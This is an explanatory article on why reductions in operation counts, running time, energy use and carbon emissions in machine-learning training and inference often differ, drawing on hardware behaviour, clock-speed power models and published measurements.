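# Why savings in compute, energy and carbon do not match one another in machine learning

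## Compute, energy and carbon: what each one measures

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output through very large numbers of multiplications and additions. That arithmetic takes time on specialised chips, the chips use electricity, and generating the electricity emits greenhouse gases. Researchers who make a model more efficient can therefore report the saving in arithmetic, time, electricity or emissions, and a method that halves one of these may cut the next by a third, leave it unchanged or even raise it.

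An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, commonly a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A training run is the whole process of fitting one model to its examples. The hardware processes the examples together in small groups called batches, and the model's internal settings change after each batch. An epoch is one pass through the entire dataset. Inference is using the finished model on new input, for instance to label a photograph.

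One common training job gives a sense of scale for most of the measures below. The job is to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million labelled pictures. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, measured the time and energy this job used on one Nvidia A100 GPU, and treated 300 epochs as a typical full run.

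### Measures of compute

The operation count, or FLOPs (floating-point operations), is the number of arithmetic operations a model needs for a task. A researcher can calculate it from the model's design without running the model. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needs 1.42 billion operations to label one picture, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021). One of the most accurate image classifiers of 2021 needs 1,040 billion.

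FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which measures the speed of the hardware, not a property of the model. Authors also disagree about whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Desislavov and colleagues count two and others count one, so published operation counts for the same model can differ by a factor of two.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million of them, which take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. The parameter count is a good guide to whether a model fits in memory, but a poorer guide to how much computation the model does. The Universal Transformer, a language model, uses the same parameters several times over. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) found that it compared well with a standard language model when judged by parameter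 count and badly when judged by operation count. Feeding a classifier larger images also adds operations without adding parameters. In practice, designers tend to scale everything up together, and Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation between parameters and operations of 0.77 among convolutional networks (the classic design for images) and 0.99 among transformers (the design behind current language models).

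Running time is the elapsed time from start to finish. Accelerator-hours are the running time multiplied by the number of accelerators. One epoch of the ResNet-50 job took 40.7 minutes, so 300 epochs take about 204 accelerator-hours, or eight and a half days on the single chip. Eight chips sharing the work perfectly would finish in just over a day but use the same number of accelerator-hours.

An operation count is available at the design stage, when it can help a team choose between candidate models, while accelerator-hours appear in a computing centre's job records after the run. In *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications*, a guide for climate modellers, Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues (2026) recommend the operation count for this early comparison but warn that it cannot be converted directly into energy or carbon because it does not account for hardware.

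### Measures of energy and emissions

Power draw is the rate at which hardware uses electricity, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power added up over time, measured in joules or, for larger amounts, kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh is 3.6 million joules. The ResNet-50 job used 0.394 kWh per epoch, enough to boil nearly four litres of water. Each epoch took 40.7 minutes, so the GPU and main processor together drew about 580 watts on average. The full 300 epochs would use 118 kWh.

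Emissions are measured in grams, kilograms or tonnes of CO2-equivalent (CO2e), a unit that converts methane, nitrous oxide and the other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Multiplying electricity use by its carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, gives the emissions. At the world average of 445 grams that Wilson and colleagues use, one epoch emits about 175 grams and the full run about 53 kilograms. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of about 1.2 tonnes for one passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York, equal to about 23 such training runs.

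### The chain as a product

Patterson and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, calculate the energy of a training run as hours × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE, then multiply by carbon intensity to get emissions. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Most of the rest goes to cooling and power supply losses. The world average PUE is 1.56, according to *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026), so each kilowatt-hour of computing comes with 0.56 kWh of overhead.

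Splitting the accelerator time into two factors brings the operation count into the same formula:

operational emissions = operations × time per operation × mean power × PUE × carbon intensity

total emissions = operational emissions + embodied emissions

Time per operation here means the job's total accelerator time divided by its operation count, so it includes any time the chip spends waiting. Multiplying operations by seconds per operation gives seconds, and multiplying by watts gives joules. PUE has no unit, so the result stays in joules until it is converted to kilowatt-hours and multiplied by carbon intensity to give grams. Embodied emissions, from making the hardware and buildings, are not included in the product because they do not depend on how much electricity the job uses.

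Operational emissions are the product of the number of operations, the time per operation, mean power and carbon intensity. If a new method halves the number of operations and the other factors stay the same, running time, energy and operational emissions also halve. When the other factors change, the savings match only if those changes happen to cancel out. Time per operation depends on how well the arithmetic suits the chip. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) found that parts of a network with equal operation counts took unequal times on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Mean power depends on how hard the job works the hardware, and carbon intensity varies with the place and the hour.

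In a hypothetical example, a team redesigns a model to halve its operations. The remaining operations each take 30% longer because they suit the chip less well, and the chip draws 10% more power while running them. The team also happens to run the new version on a grid with 50% higher carbon intensity.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Old model | New model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, in trillions | 10 million | 5 million | × 0.5 |
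| Accelerator time per trillion operations | 0.0576 s | 0.0749 s | × 1.3 |
| Accelerator time | 160 h | 104 h | × 0.65 |
| Mean power | 500 W | 550 W | × 1.1 |
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.25 | × 1 |
| Energy | 100 kWh | 71.5 kWh | × 0.715 |
| Carbon intensity | 400 g/kWh | 600 g/kWh | × 1.5 |
| Operational emissions | 40 kg | 42.9 kg | × 1.07 |

In the example, halving the operations saves 35% of the accelerator time and 28.5% of the energy, but emissions rise by 7%. Halving the operations lowers emissions only if the remaining factors multiply to less than 2, and here they multiply to 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 2.145.

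The redesign did not cause the last factor. The old model would have emitted 60 kg on the dirtier grid, so on that grid the new model cuts emissions by 28.5%, the same as its energy saving. This comparison isolates the effect of the redesign, while the original one, which is also arithmetically correct, shows how the team's actual emissions changed.

Patterson and colleagues report a real case with the same structure, using measured power. They compared a language model, Transformer (Big), with Evolved Transformer (Medium), a design found by automated search that reaches the same accuracy. Both trained on eight P100 GPUs. The evolved model needed 36% fewer operations, but the chips ran them more slowly, at 4.7 trillion per second instead of 6.7 trillion, so training time fell only from 3.5 days to 3.2. Mean power fell from 296 to 271 watts per chip. For training in Google's Iowa data centre,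 the energy comes to 221 kWh for Transformer (Big) and 185 kWh for Evolved Transformer (Medium), a saving of 16%. With the data centre and its grid held fixed, emissions also fall by 16%.

In the same comparison, energy and emissions fall by different amounts. Training Transformer (Big) in an average American data centre would have taken 316 kWh, and moving it to Iowa, with a PUE of 1.11 instead of 1.59, would have cut that by 30%. Emissions would have fallen by only 22%, before counting Google's own purchases of clean power, because the Iowa grid emitted 478 grams per kilowatt-hour against a national average of 429.

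When embodied emissions stay fixed, a job's total emissions fall by a smaller percentage than its operational emissions. For example, if embodied emissions make up a fifth of the total, a 50% cut in operational emissions cuts the total by 40%.

### Efficiency and saving

People often use "efficiency" and "saving" as if they were the same number. An efficiency is work done per unit of resource, such as pictures classified per joule. A saving is the number of units avoided for the same work, usually as a share of what the job used before. If efficiency rises by a factor of *k*, the job needs 1/*k* of the resource, and so

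saving = 1 − 1/*k*

Doubling efficiency is a 100% improvement in efficiency but saves 50%, and quadrupling it saves 75%. When Patterson and colleagues moved Transformer (Big) from P100 GPUs to Google's TPU v2 chips, its energy use fell from 221 to 40 kWh, which is 5.5 times the efficiency and an 82% saving. Doubling the efficiency again would save another 20 kWh, or 9% of the original amount. Two successive savings of 50% total 75%, not 100%, because the second applies only to what remains after the first.

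Efficiency also depends on what counts as the work. On the P100 chips, Evolved Transformer used about 31% more energy per operation than the model it replaced, so it is less efficient by that measure. It is more efficient per trained model of equal accuracy, which is the measure that matters to someone who wants the model. Efficiency does not measure total energy use. A team that makes its training twice as energy-efficient and then trains twice as many models uses as much energy as before.

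### Where the warning comes from

The habit of reporting operation counts owes much to *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a position paper which argued that researchers should judge new work by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. It recommended the operation count, which is the same on every machine and which, it argued, is tied to energy use and strongly correlated with running time. It found problems with the other measures. Emissions depend on the local electricity supply, so laboratories in different places cannot compare them. Electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, and models with similar parameter counts can do very different amounts of work.

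The Green AI proposal's case for using operation counts to compare model designs fairly still holds. The counts are attractive mainly because they don't depend on hardware, but for the same reason they leave out hardware's effect on energy use. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, measured the energy use of a range of trained image classifiers. They found that operation counts hardly correlated with energy use across designs, but correlated almost perfectly among versions of a single design. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, objected to the Green AI proposal because the count correlates poorly with the energy use of GPUs and TPUs, and offered a corrected formula.

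Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency is Not Enough*, extended the objection to compute, energy and carbon together, writing that compute efficiency ≠ energy efficiency ≠ carbon efficiency. Part of their evidence came from a catalogue of 423,624 small image networks with recorded training costs. Networks of equal size differed widely in training time, and training time did not determine energy use. Three years later, Wilson and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, still called it a "common misconception" that gains in one measure carry over proportionally to the others.

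In two samples of machine-learning papers, more reported time than energy. Henderson and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from the 2019 proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Of these, 45 reported running time, 17 reported some measure of computational complexity, one measured energy and none gave carbon. Wilson and colleagues looked at ten papers on subset selection, which means choosing part of a dataset and training only on that part. Eight gave computational efficiency as a motive and three gave energy efficiency. Six reported time savings and one reported energy savings. The sample is small and Wilson and colleagues do not list the papers, so the count is best read as an illustration, though it matches the pattern in the larger, older sample.

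The other papers report a proxy, an easily obtained quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Some authors are open about this. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) test a way of training many candidate models at once and stopping the weak ones early. They report the share of epochs saved as a proxy for compute and energy, and state that they did not measure energy. They give the same reason that Schwartz and colleagues gave for using operation counts, which is that the number does not depend on hardware. But some of their candidate groups contain networks of different widths, and an epoch of a wide network takes more operations than an epoch of a narrow one. If the wide networks tend to be more accurate and so survive, the epochs saved come mostly from narrow networks, and the share of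 epochs saved overstates the share of compute saved.

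## From operation counts to running time

An accelerator running a model does arithmetic and moves numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, but the operation count covers only the arithmetic. When the moving takes longer than the arithmetic, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the run, and cutting operations leaves them idle for longer without shortening the run.

### The roofline bound

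Two figures from a chip's specification set a minimum running time. Peak speed is the largest number of operations the chip can do per second, and memory bandwidth is the largest number of bytes it can move to or from memory per second. The chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so arithmetic and data movement can overlap, but the job cannot finish before the slower of them does:

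running time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of the chip's attainable speed slopes upward and then runs flat.

Suppose one step of a model needs 10^12 operations and moves 10^11 bytes, on a chip that can do 10^14 operations and move 2 × 10^12 bytes a second. The arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds (ms) and the data movement 50 ms, so the step takes at least 50 ms. Halving only the operations cuts the arithmetic to 5 ms, but the step still takes at least 50 ms. Halving only the bytes would reduce the minimum to 25 ms.

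The step does 10 operations for each byte it moves. The chip could do 50 in the time it takes to move one byte, so it runs at a fifth of its peak speed at best. Engineers call such work memory-bound. On this chip, work above 50 operations per byte is compute-bound. Cutting operations shortens the minimum time only for compute-bound work. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) applies this bound to language models on personal devices and expresses it as a speed, the smaller of peak speed and operations per byte × bandwidth. It compares running models with limits measured on the device, which is sensible because chips rarely reach their specified figures.

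On Nvidia's A100, reading memory takes longer than arithmetic when a program does fewer than 156 operations per byte read, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Text generation falls far below that. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads every parameter and typically uses it for one multiplication and one addition. In the guide's example, the chip reads 140 gigabytes to do 140 billion operations, or one operation per byte. At the A100's rates, the reading takes 70 ms and the arithmetic 0.45 ms, so the chip runs at about 0.6% of its peak speed. Training the same kind of model on large batches exceeds 200 operations per byte, so cutting operations can shorten the run.

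Operators of language models often generate text for many users at once, which lets the chip use each parameter several times after loading it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for large batches. If parameters were the only data moving to or from memory, serving 32 users together would take 32 times as many operations as serving one but the same minimum time, because 32 operations per byte is still well under the 156 at which computation would become the limit.

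*KernelSight-LM* (2026) also notes that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out that memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than peak speed, so newer GPUs need more operations per byte to run at full speed. A redesign that saved time on an older chip by removing operations may save less time, or none, on a newer one.

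### Equal counts, unequal times

The roofline gives a minimum, and real layers can take much longer. The clearest evidence comes from convolutional layers, the main component of older image classifiers. Such a layer slides a small filter across a grid of positions, multiplying the numbers under the filter by its parameters and adding up the results. Each position holds several numbers, one for each channel. The count is

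operations = 2 × filter height × filter width × input channels × output channels × grid height × grid width

Convolutional layers with many different shapes can have the same operation count. Asperti and colleagues timed four such layers, all with 1 × 1 filters and 327.68 million operations, on an Nvidia Quadro T2000, a laptop GPU. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layers' shapes.

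| Grid | Input and output channels | Parameters, millions | Time, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 12,800 and 12,800 | 163.8 | 6.39 |
| 1 × 2 | 6,400 and 12,800 | 81.9 | 3.22 |
| 2 × 2 | 6,400 and 6,400 | 41.0 | 1.63 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,200 and 3,200 | 10.2 | 0.45 |

The slowest layer takes 14 times as long as the fastest. Asperti and colleagues attribute the gap to parallelism. A GPU has many arithmetic units, which can process different grid positions at the same time because the positions do not depend on one another. Data movement probably contributes too. A layer with more grid positions reuses parameters that the chip has already loaded, and the times in the table closely follow the number of parameters to read.

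Asperti and colleagues then enlarged the filter while holding the count constant. When they compensated by shrinking the grid, time rose steeply, possibly with the square of the filter's width. When they compensated by cutting channels, it stayed roughly level apart from unusually fast 1 × 1 filters. They concluded that the chip spreads work across grid positions easily and across the positions inside a filter much less easily, and proposed multiplying the count by a correction:

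correction = [(S₀ + β(S − S₀)) ÷ S]^γ

Here S is the number of grid positions, S₀ is a small number that grows slowly with filter size (it equals 1 for a 1 × 1 filter), and β and γ are constants fitted to the chip. Because β is close to zero, extra grid positions add little running time. For the fastest layer in the table, the corrected count predicted 0.61 ms, and the measured time was 0.45 ms. The raw count implies 6.4 ms, the same as for the slowest layer.

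### The replication on a newer chip

Barba Roque and Cruz repeated these experiments on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU with 16 times as many cores as the T2000 and 72 megabytes of cache (fast memory on the chip) instead of one. The layers ran about ten times faster. The main finding held, since layers with equal operation counts still took different amounts of time and large grids still ran faster than large filters.

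The results were less regular than in 2021. In one series the filter grew and the grid shrank while the operation count stayed fixed. The layer with 150 input and 150 output channels slowed down as expected until the filter passed 19 × 19, when its running time dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 ms. With larger filters it ran faster than the layer with 100 input and 100 output channels, which needs less than half as many operations.

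Running time rose in steps while the number of operations rose steadily. Barba Roque and Cruz measured every grid width from 1 to 650 and found large jumps in time at 164, 246, 328 and 492, with only a slight rise in between. When they varied the number of output channels, time jumped at 101, 192, 257, 385 and 513. Layers whose output channels were a multiple of 4 also ran 17 to 20% faster than their neighbours. Reducing a layer from 256 output channels to 255 would therefore cut its operations by 0.4% but lengthen its running time by roughly a fifth. The older chip had also shown steps, including one at a grid width of about 420 and others as output channels increased. But the 2021 study sampled only 32 sizes in each of these experiments, too few to show whether the older chip also had differences between neighbouring sizes, such as the advantage of multiples of 4.

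The correction formula mostly failed on the new chip. It came within about 5% in the experiment that matches the table above, but underestimated the time in most of the others, by about half when the grid grew wider and by more for 1 × 1 filters on large grids. One reason is that it has no term for channels, which mattered a great deal on the 4090. But the 2021 study published its measurements without the code for timing or fitting, and its prediction function includes an unexplained multiplier of 0.0375. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess how the original fit worked, so some of the failure may come from their guesses rather than the chip.

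### Caches, software and skipped operations

Barba Roque and Cruz suggest two likely causes for the jumps. One is that a slightly larger input may no longer fit in the cache, so the chip has to access main memory more often. The other is that Nvidia's library contains several convolution routines, some designed to use less arithmetic and others less memory, and can switch between them when the input size changes. The operation count doesn't reflect this switch because it comes from the textbook formula whichever routine runs.

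Cache limits also show up in whole networks. Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, at sizes from 32 parameters to 33 million. They measured the whole server's energy use, and the GPU servers drew at least 374 watts even when idle, so much of the measured energy depends on how long training took. On GPUs, the energy per training example barely rose until the network reached about a million parameters, then rose roughly linearly. A million parameters take up about 4 megabytes, which is close to the 6 megabytes that the GPU's main cache holds. The smallest networks may also have had too little work to use all of the GPU's arithmetic units.

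Cutting such a network from a million parameters to a hundred thousand removes about 90% of its operations but saves very little energy. It can even increase the total energy used in training, because smaller networks needed more epochs to reach a given error. Tripp and colleagues found that the network that took the least energy to train was almost always one whose working data just filled a cache or slightly overflowed it. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any such cache can hold.

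Pruning can also lower the operation count without shortening the running time. It usually means setting the least useful parameters to zero, and authors then leave multiplications by zero out of the count. But a GPU normally loads and multiplies whole blocks of numbers, zeros included, so a network with 90% zeros can have 90% fewer counted operations and run no faster. Special routines skip the zeros, but they have to store the position of each remaining parameter. If a parameter and its position take four bytes each, a half-zero layer takes as much memory as the full one did. The remaining numbers are also scattered, which makes them harder to process efficiently on parallel hardware. Wright and colleagues warn that inefficient sparse operations can raise a network's energy use even though it computes less.

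Removing whole channels is a safer way to reduce running time than zeroing individual weights, because the layer becomes smaller and the chip does fewer operations and moves fewer bytes. But running time changes in jumps as the number of channels changes, so the time saved depends on which side of a jump the new number falls. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the bytes but not the number of operations, and it sometimes increases time and energy.

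### Whole models

Some of these irregularities could average out in a complete model, which combines many layers, but the evidence from whole models is mixed. In *How to use model architecture and training environment*, del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) trained five image classifiers on an RTX 3090 to tell whether a chessboard square was empty. The classifiers' operation counts ranged from 0.20 to 10.53 billion per picture, a factor of more than 50, yet training time per picture differed only slightly. NASNet Mobile, with 0.37 billion operations, took longer than VGG16, with 10.53 billion. The GPU was computing 90% of the time with VGG16 but less than half the time with NASNet Mobile, which suggests that the chip was too big for the smaller model.

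Operation counts can also mislead an automated search for efficient models. *Beyond FLOPs* (Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella, 2026) examined MORPH, an existing method for knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. MORPH searches for student designs that are accurate, small and robust and that have low operation counts, using the count as a stand-in for energy. The researchers measured the inference energy of MORPH's students on an RTX 4090, repeating each measurement 20 times. Processor power stayed nearly constant, so the processor's energy use depended on running time alone.

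Each student model did one of two tasks. In vulnerability prediction (flagging insecure C code), models with higher operation counts generally used more energy, and the association was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷). In clone detection (recognising that two pieces of Java code do the same thing), the test found no reliable association (p = 0.17). The number of attention heads, which affects how a model compares parts of its input, was strongly associated with energy on both tasks. These p-values are a guide to whether a link exists, but they indicate little about how strong it is.

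Even on vulnerability prediction, students with fewer operations sometimes used much more energy. One with 1.16 billion operations used 41,122 joules on the test set, while another with 5.27 billion used 11,945. In clone detection, a student with 0.20 billion operations used 8,001 joules and one with 2.4 billion used 4,423.

Barba Roque and colleagues then replaced the operation count in the search with predictions from a model trained on measured energy. For clone detection, the task where the count had failed, the median student needed 24% more operations but used 33% less energy. For vulnerability prediction, median energy rose by 35%, but this could be chance because students varied widely from one search to the next.

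The largest comparison of this kind, by Wright and colleagues, covers 423,624 small image networks built from the same few types of layer. It includes parameter counts, training time and energy, but not operation counts. Wright and colleagues attribute the wide scatter among the three measures to choices that are not reflected in the parameter count, such as activation functions and connections that bypass layers. They show the scatter in plots but do not quantify it with correlation coefficients.

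The data come from Bakhtiarifard, Igel and Selvan (2022), in *EC-NAS*, who measured the training energy of 4,310 of the networks on one type of GPU and used a small neural network to predict it for nearly all the rest. Errors in those predictions may add to the scatter or hide some of it. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say that training time generally correlates with energy on a single type of hardware, and their search results support this. The most accurate networks they found took 2,556 seconds and 0.62 kWh to train on average, while a slightly less accurate set took 307 seconds and 0.07 kWh, a reduction of 88% in time and 89% in energy. They also found that swapping one layer type for another sometimes raised energy without lengthening training, so time and energy do not change together for every change of design.

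### When the count is good enough

Operation counts still have the advantages for which Schwartz and colleagues recommended them, but running times depend on the machine. The ten-fold gap between the T2000 and the 4090 is due to the chips and would be larger than most differences between models. Developers also often lack access to the hardware needed for accurate measurement.

Operation counts also help predict energy use. Across their five classifiers, del Rey and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between operation count and training energy, between 0.70 and 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They caution that the data varied a great deal. Two of the five, NASNet Mobile and Xception, used the same energy per picture (0.34 joules), although Xception's operation count is eight times as high. A correlation of this strength is enough to roughly rank very different models,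 but not to determine which of any two uses more energy.

In *Accuracy is not the only metric that matters*, Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023) found that operation counts predicted energy use well for randomly generated layers but much less well for established networks. They measured the energy used by convolutional layers with randomly chosen shapes on a CPU rather than a GPU, and fitted a model with the operation count as its only input. On random layers not used for fitting, the model had an R² of 0.998, meaning that it accounted for nearly all the variation in energy. On the convolutional layers of four well-known image classifiers, its R² was only 0.314. Adding up the predictions for all the layers in each classifier gave estimates for the complete networks with an R² of 0.352.

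The low scores are weaker evidence against the operation count than they seem. Getzner and colleagues' estimates were mostly too high, and more so for the more demanding networks. Such an error can leave the ranking of networks correct while making the percentage differences between them wrong. Adding a few layers from real networks to the fitting data improved the predictions considerably. Both results suggest that the count needs calibrating on models similar to the ones being compared.

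Operation counts are most reliable for comparing versions of a single design, where Henderson and colleagues found that they correlated almost perfectly with energy. Such versions contain the same kinds of layer in similar proportions, so time per operation changes little between them and running time is roughly proportional to the operation count. Training one model on fewer examples is a similar case, because the work per example stays the same.

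Operation counts are therefore good enough for choosing which versions of a design to test, if the versions will run on the same chip with the same software and batch size, and if the work is compute-bound and large enough to keep the chip busy. The counts must also differ by enough to outweigh irregularities in the chip's running time. Halving a design's count will very probably save time, but a 5% cut may not, because adding or removing a single channel can change a layer's running time by a fifth.

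A team can usually do a short trial run to estimate the percentage saving in time. Del Rey and colleagues found that epoch length varied very little under fixed settings, so the team can time a few epochs of the old and new versions and multiply the time per epoch by the number of epochs each version will need.

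## From running time to energy

A new method saves the same percentage of energy as of time only if the hardware draws the same power as before, and often it does not. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025) trained the weather-forecasting model FourCastNet on 16 A100 GPUs and then on 16 of the newer H100s. The H100s finished in 32.3 hours instead of 43.3, a saving of 25%. Both runs used 145 kWh, because the H100 machines drew about a third more power.

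Energy is mean power times running time, and 0.745 of the time at 1.35 times the power comes to almost exactly the same energy.

### Static and dynamic power

A chip draws static power merely by being on, largely because small currents leak through transistors that are not switching. Dynamic power is the extra power the chip draws by switching its circuits. Each switch takes an amount of energy that grows with the square of the supply voltage, and the number of switches per second grows with the clock speed, the rate at which the circuits step through their work. So

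dynamic power ∝ C × V² × f

where V is the voltage, f is the clock speed and C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits that are switching. C depends on the job. A chip that is waiting for data from memory switches few of its arithmetic circuits and draws less power than one that is multiplying continuously at the same clock speed.

A faster clock needs a higher voltage because the transistors have less time to switch. If voltage rises in proportion to the clock, dynamic power rises with the cube of the clock. *GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025), a system that adjusts GPU clocks while a language model answers users, uses this approximation. Halving the clock then cuts dynamic power to an eighth, but a job limited by arithmetic takes twice as long, so its dynamic energy falls to a quarter. The job needs the same number of switches at either speed, but each switch uses less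 energy at the lower voltage.

Raising the clock speed increases dynamic energy but reduces static energy, because the chip draws static power throughout the job and a faster clock shortens the job. Static energy dominates at very low clock speeds and dynamic energy at very high ones, so a graph of energy against clock speed is U-shaped, with the minimum somewhere in between.

### The cheapest clock in a simple model

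Suppose a chip draws 100 W of static power and, at full clock, 300 W of dynamic power that falls with the cube of the clock. If s is the clock as a share of its full speed, then

power = 100 + 300 × s³ watts

If s is the processor's clock speed as a fraction of full speed, the running time of compute-limited work is proportional to 1/s. For work that at full clock speed spends half its time waiting for memory, running time is proportional to 0.5 + 0.5/s, because memory runs on a separate clock and does not slow down. The table gives time and energy as multiples of their values at full clock speed.

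| Clock (s) | Power, W | Time, compute-limited | Energy, compute-limited | Time, half memory-limited | Energy, half memory-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 254 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 1.125 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 150 | 1.82 | 0.68 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 108 | 3.33 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 102 | 5.00 | 1.28 | 3.00 | 0.77 |

At 80% of full clock speed, the job that is half memory-limited takes 12.5% longer and uses about 29% less energy. The compute-limited job takes 25% longer and uses 21% less energy.

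For compute-limited work, energy is proportional to 100/s + 300s², which is lowest when s³ = 100 ÷ (2 × 300), or s ≈ 0.55. The job then takes 82% longer and uses about 32% less energy. Energy changes little near this minimum, so a clock of 0.65 still saves 30% of the energy and adds only 54% to the time. The half memory-limited job uses the least energy at a clock of about 0.46, where it takes 58% longer and uses 49% less energy.

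The lowest-energy clock speed rises with static power. If static power were more than twice the dynamic power at full speed, the formula would put the lowest-energy speed above the chip's maximum, and the chip would use the least energy by running at full speed and finishing early. *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of the Energy/Frequency Convexity Rule for Nanometer-scale Application Processors* (2015) finds the same for ordinary processors, where running at full speed to finish early saves energy only when the lowest-energy speed is above the fastest one available.

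The best clock also depends on which equipment the calculation includes. If the rest of the server draws a steady 100 W while the job runs, that draw acts like extra static power, and the clock that minimizes energy for compute-limited work rises from 0.55 to 0.69. Running at 0.55 would save 32% of the chip's energy but only 9% of the energy of chip and server together. Most of the studies below measure the GPU alone, so their savings are upper estimates for the whole machine when a slower clock lengthens the job.

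### What real chips add

The cubic rule assumes that voltage falls with the clock, which stops being true once a chip reaches its minimum voltage. *Going green* (2022) measured the point where voltage stops falling at 72% of top clock on the A100 and 70% on the RTX A4000. Below that point, dynamic power falls only in proportion to the clock, and compute-limited work slows down at the same rate, so dynamic energy stays level while static energy grows. If voltage stops falling at 70% of top clock, the simple model's lowest-energy clock for compute-limited work rises from 55% to 70% of top clock, and the largest possible energy saving drops from 32% to 28%.

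Measurements on the A100, which has a top clock of 1,410 MHz and a voltage curve that bends at about 1,015 MHz, fit this well. Liu and colleagues found that a language model used the least energy at 950 to 1,050 MHz when reading users' prompts, which is mostly compute-limited work. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports an energy minimum at 990 MHz for a molecular simulation program.

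Afzal and colleagues measured power against clock speed on four Nvidia GPUs, the A40, A100, H100 and H200, and replaced the cubic rule with a formula in two pieces. Up to a transition clock f_t, power is a constant plus a term proportional to the clock. Above it,

power = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

where W₀ is the baseline power and a₂ measures how steeply power climbs at high clocks. The fitted curves were typically within 1% of the measured power. For compute-limited work, the formula gives the least energy at a clock of √(f_t² + W₀ ÷ a₂). (The approximation that Afzal and colleagues print leaves out f_t².) So the cheapest clock is never below the transition, and a larger baseline pushes it higher. The A40 and A100 had steeper curves than the H100 and H200, which favours lower clocks on the older chips.

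The baseline includes memory, whose clock normally stays fixed when an operator slows the arithmetic units. Memory power therefore does not fall with theirs, and on the H200 it can be a significant share of the total. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) slowed an H200's clock to a fifth of its speed while it generated text, and power fell only by a factor of about 1.5. The simple model, with its low static power and no voltage floor, would give a factor of 3.9.

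The most energy-efficient clock speed also depends on how busy the chip is. In *AdaptShift*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) served a 14-billion-parameter language model on an Nvidia H20. The most efficient speed was 690 MHz at three requests a second and about 1,140 MHz at eight, probably because slower steps at low demand fill time when the chip would otherwise be idle. In one of their measurements, lowering the clock speed from 1,590 to 1,140 MHz lengthened a generation step from 14.23 to 17.05 milliseconds, or 20%, and cut its energy from 5.80 to 4.69 joules, or 19%. A step limited only by compute would have lengthened by 39%.

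Chips also take time to change clock speed. On the H20 the median delay was about 9.5 milliseconds, more than half the length of such a step. Cui and colleagues estimate that this delay reduces the 19% saving to 6.9% if the slower clock is useful for only one step, and to 14.1% if it is useful for five.

The delay in changing clock speeds limits what finer control can achieve for now. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports measurements of each type of operation in a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, at many combinations of core and memory clock speeds. Choosing the best combination for every operation would save 14.6% of training energy with a 0.6% slowdown, while using one combination for each whole pass through the network would save 2%. Both figures are sums of operations measured separately on a single RTX 3080 Ti. Changing the clock speed with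 Nvidia's own tool took more than 100 milliseconds on that machine, so the 14.6% saving is what faster switching could allow.

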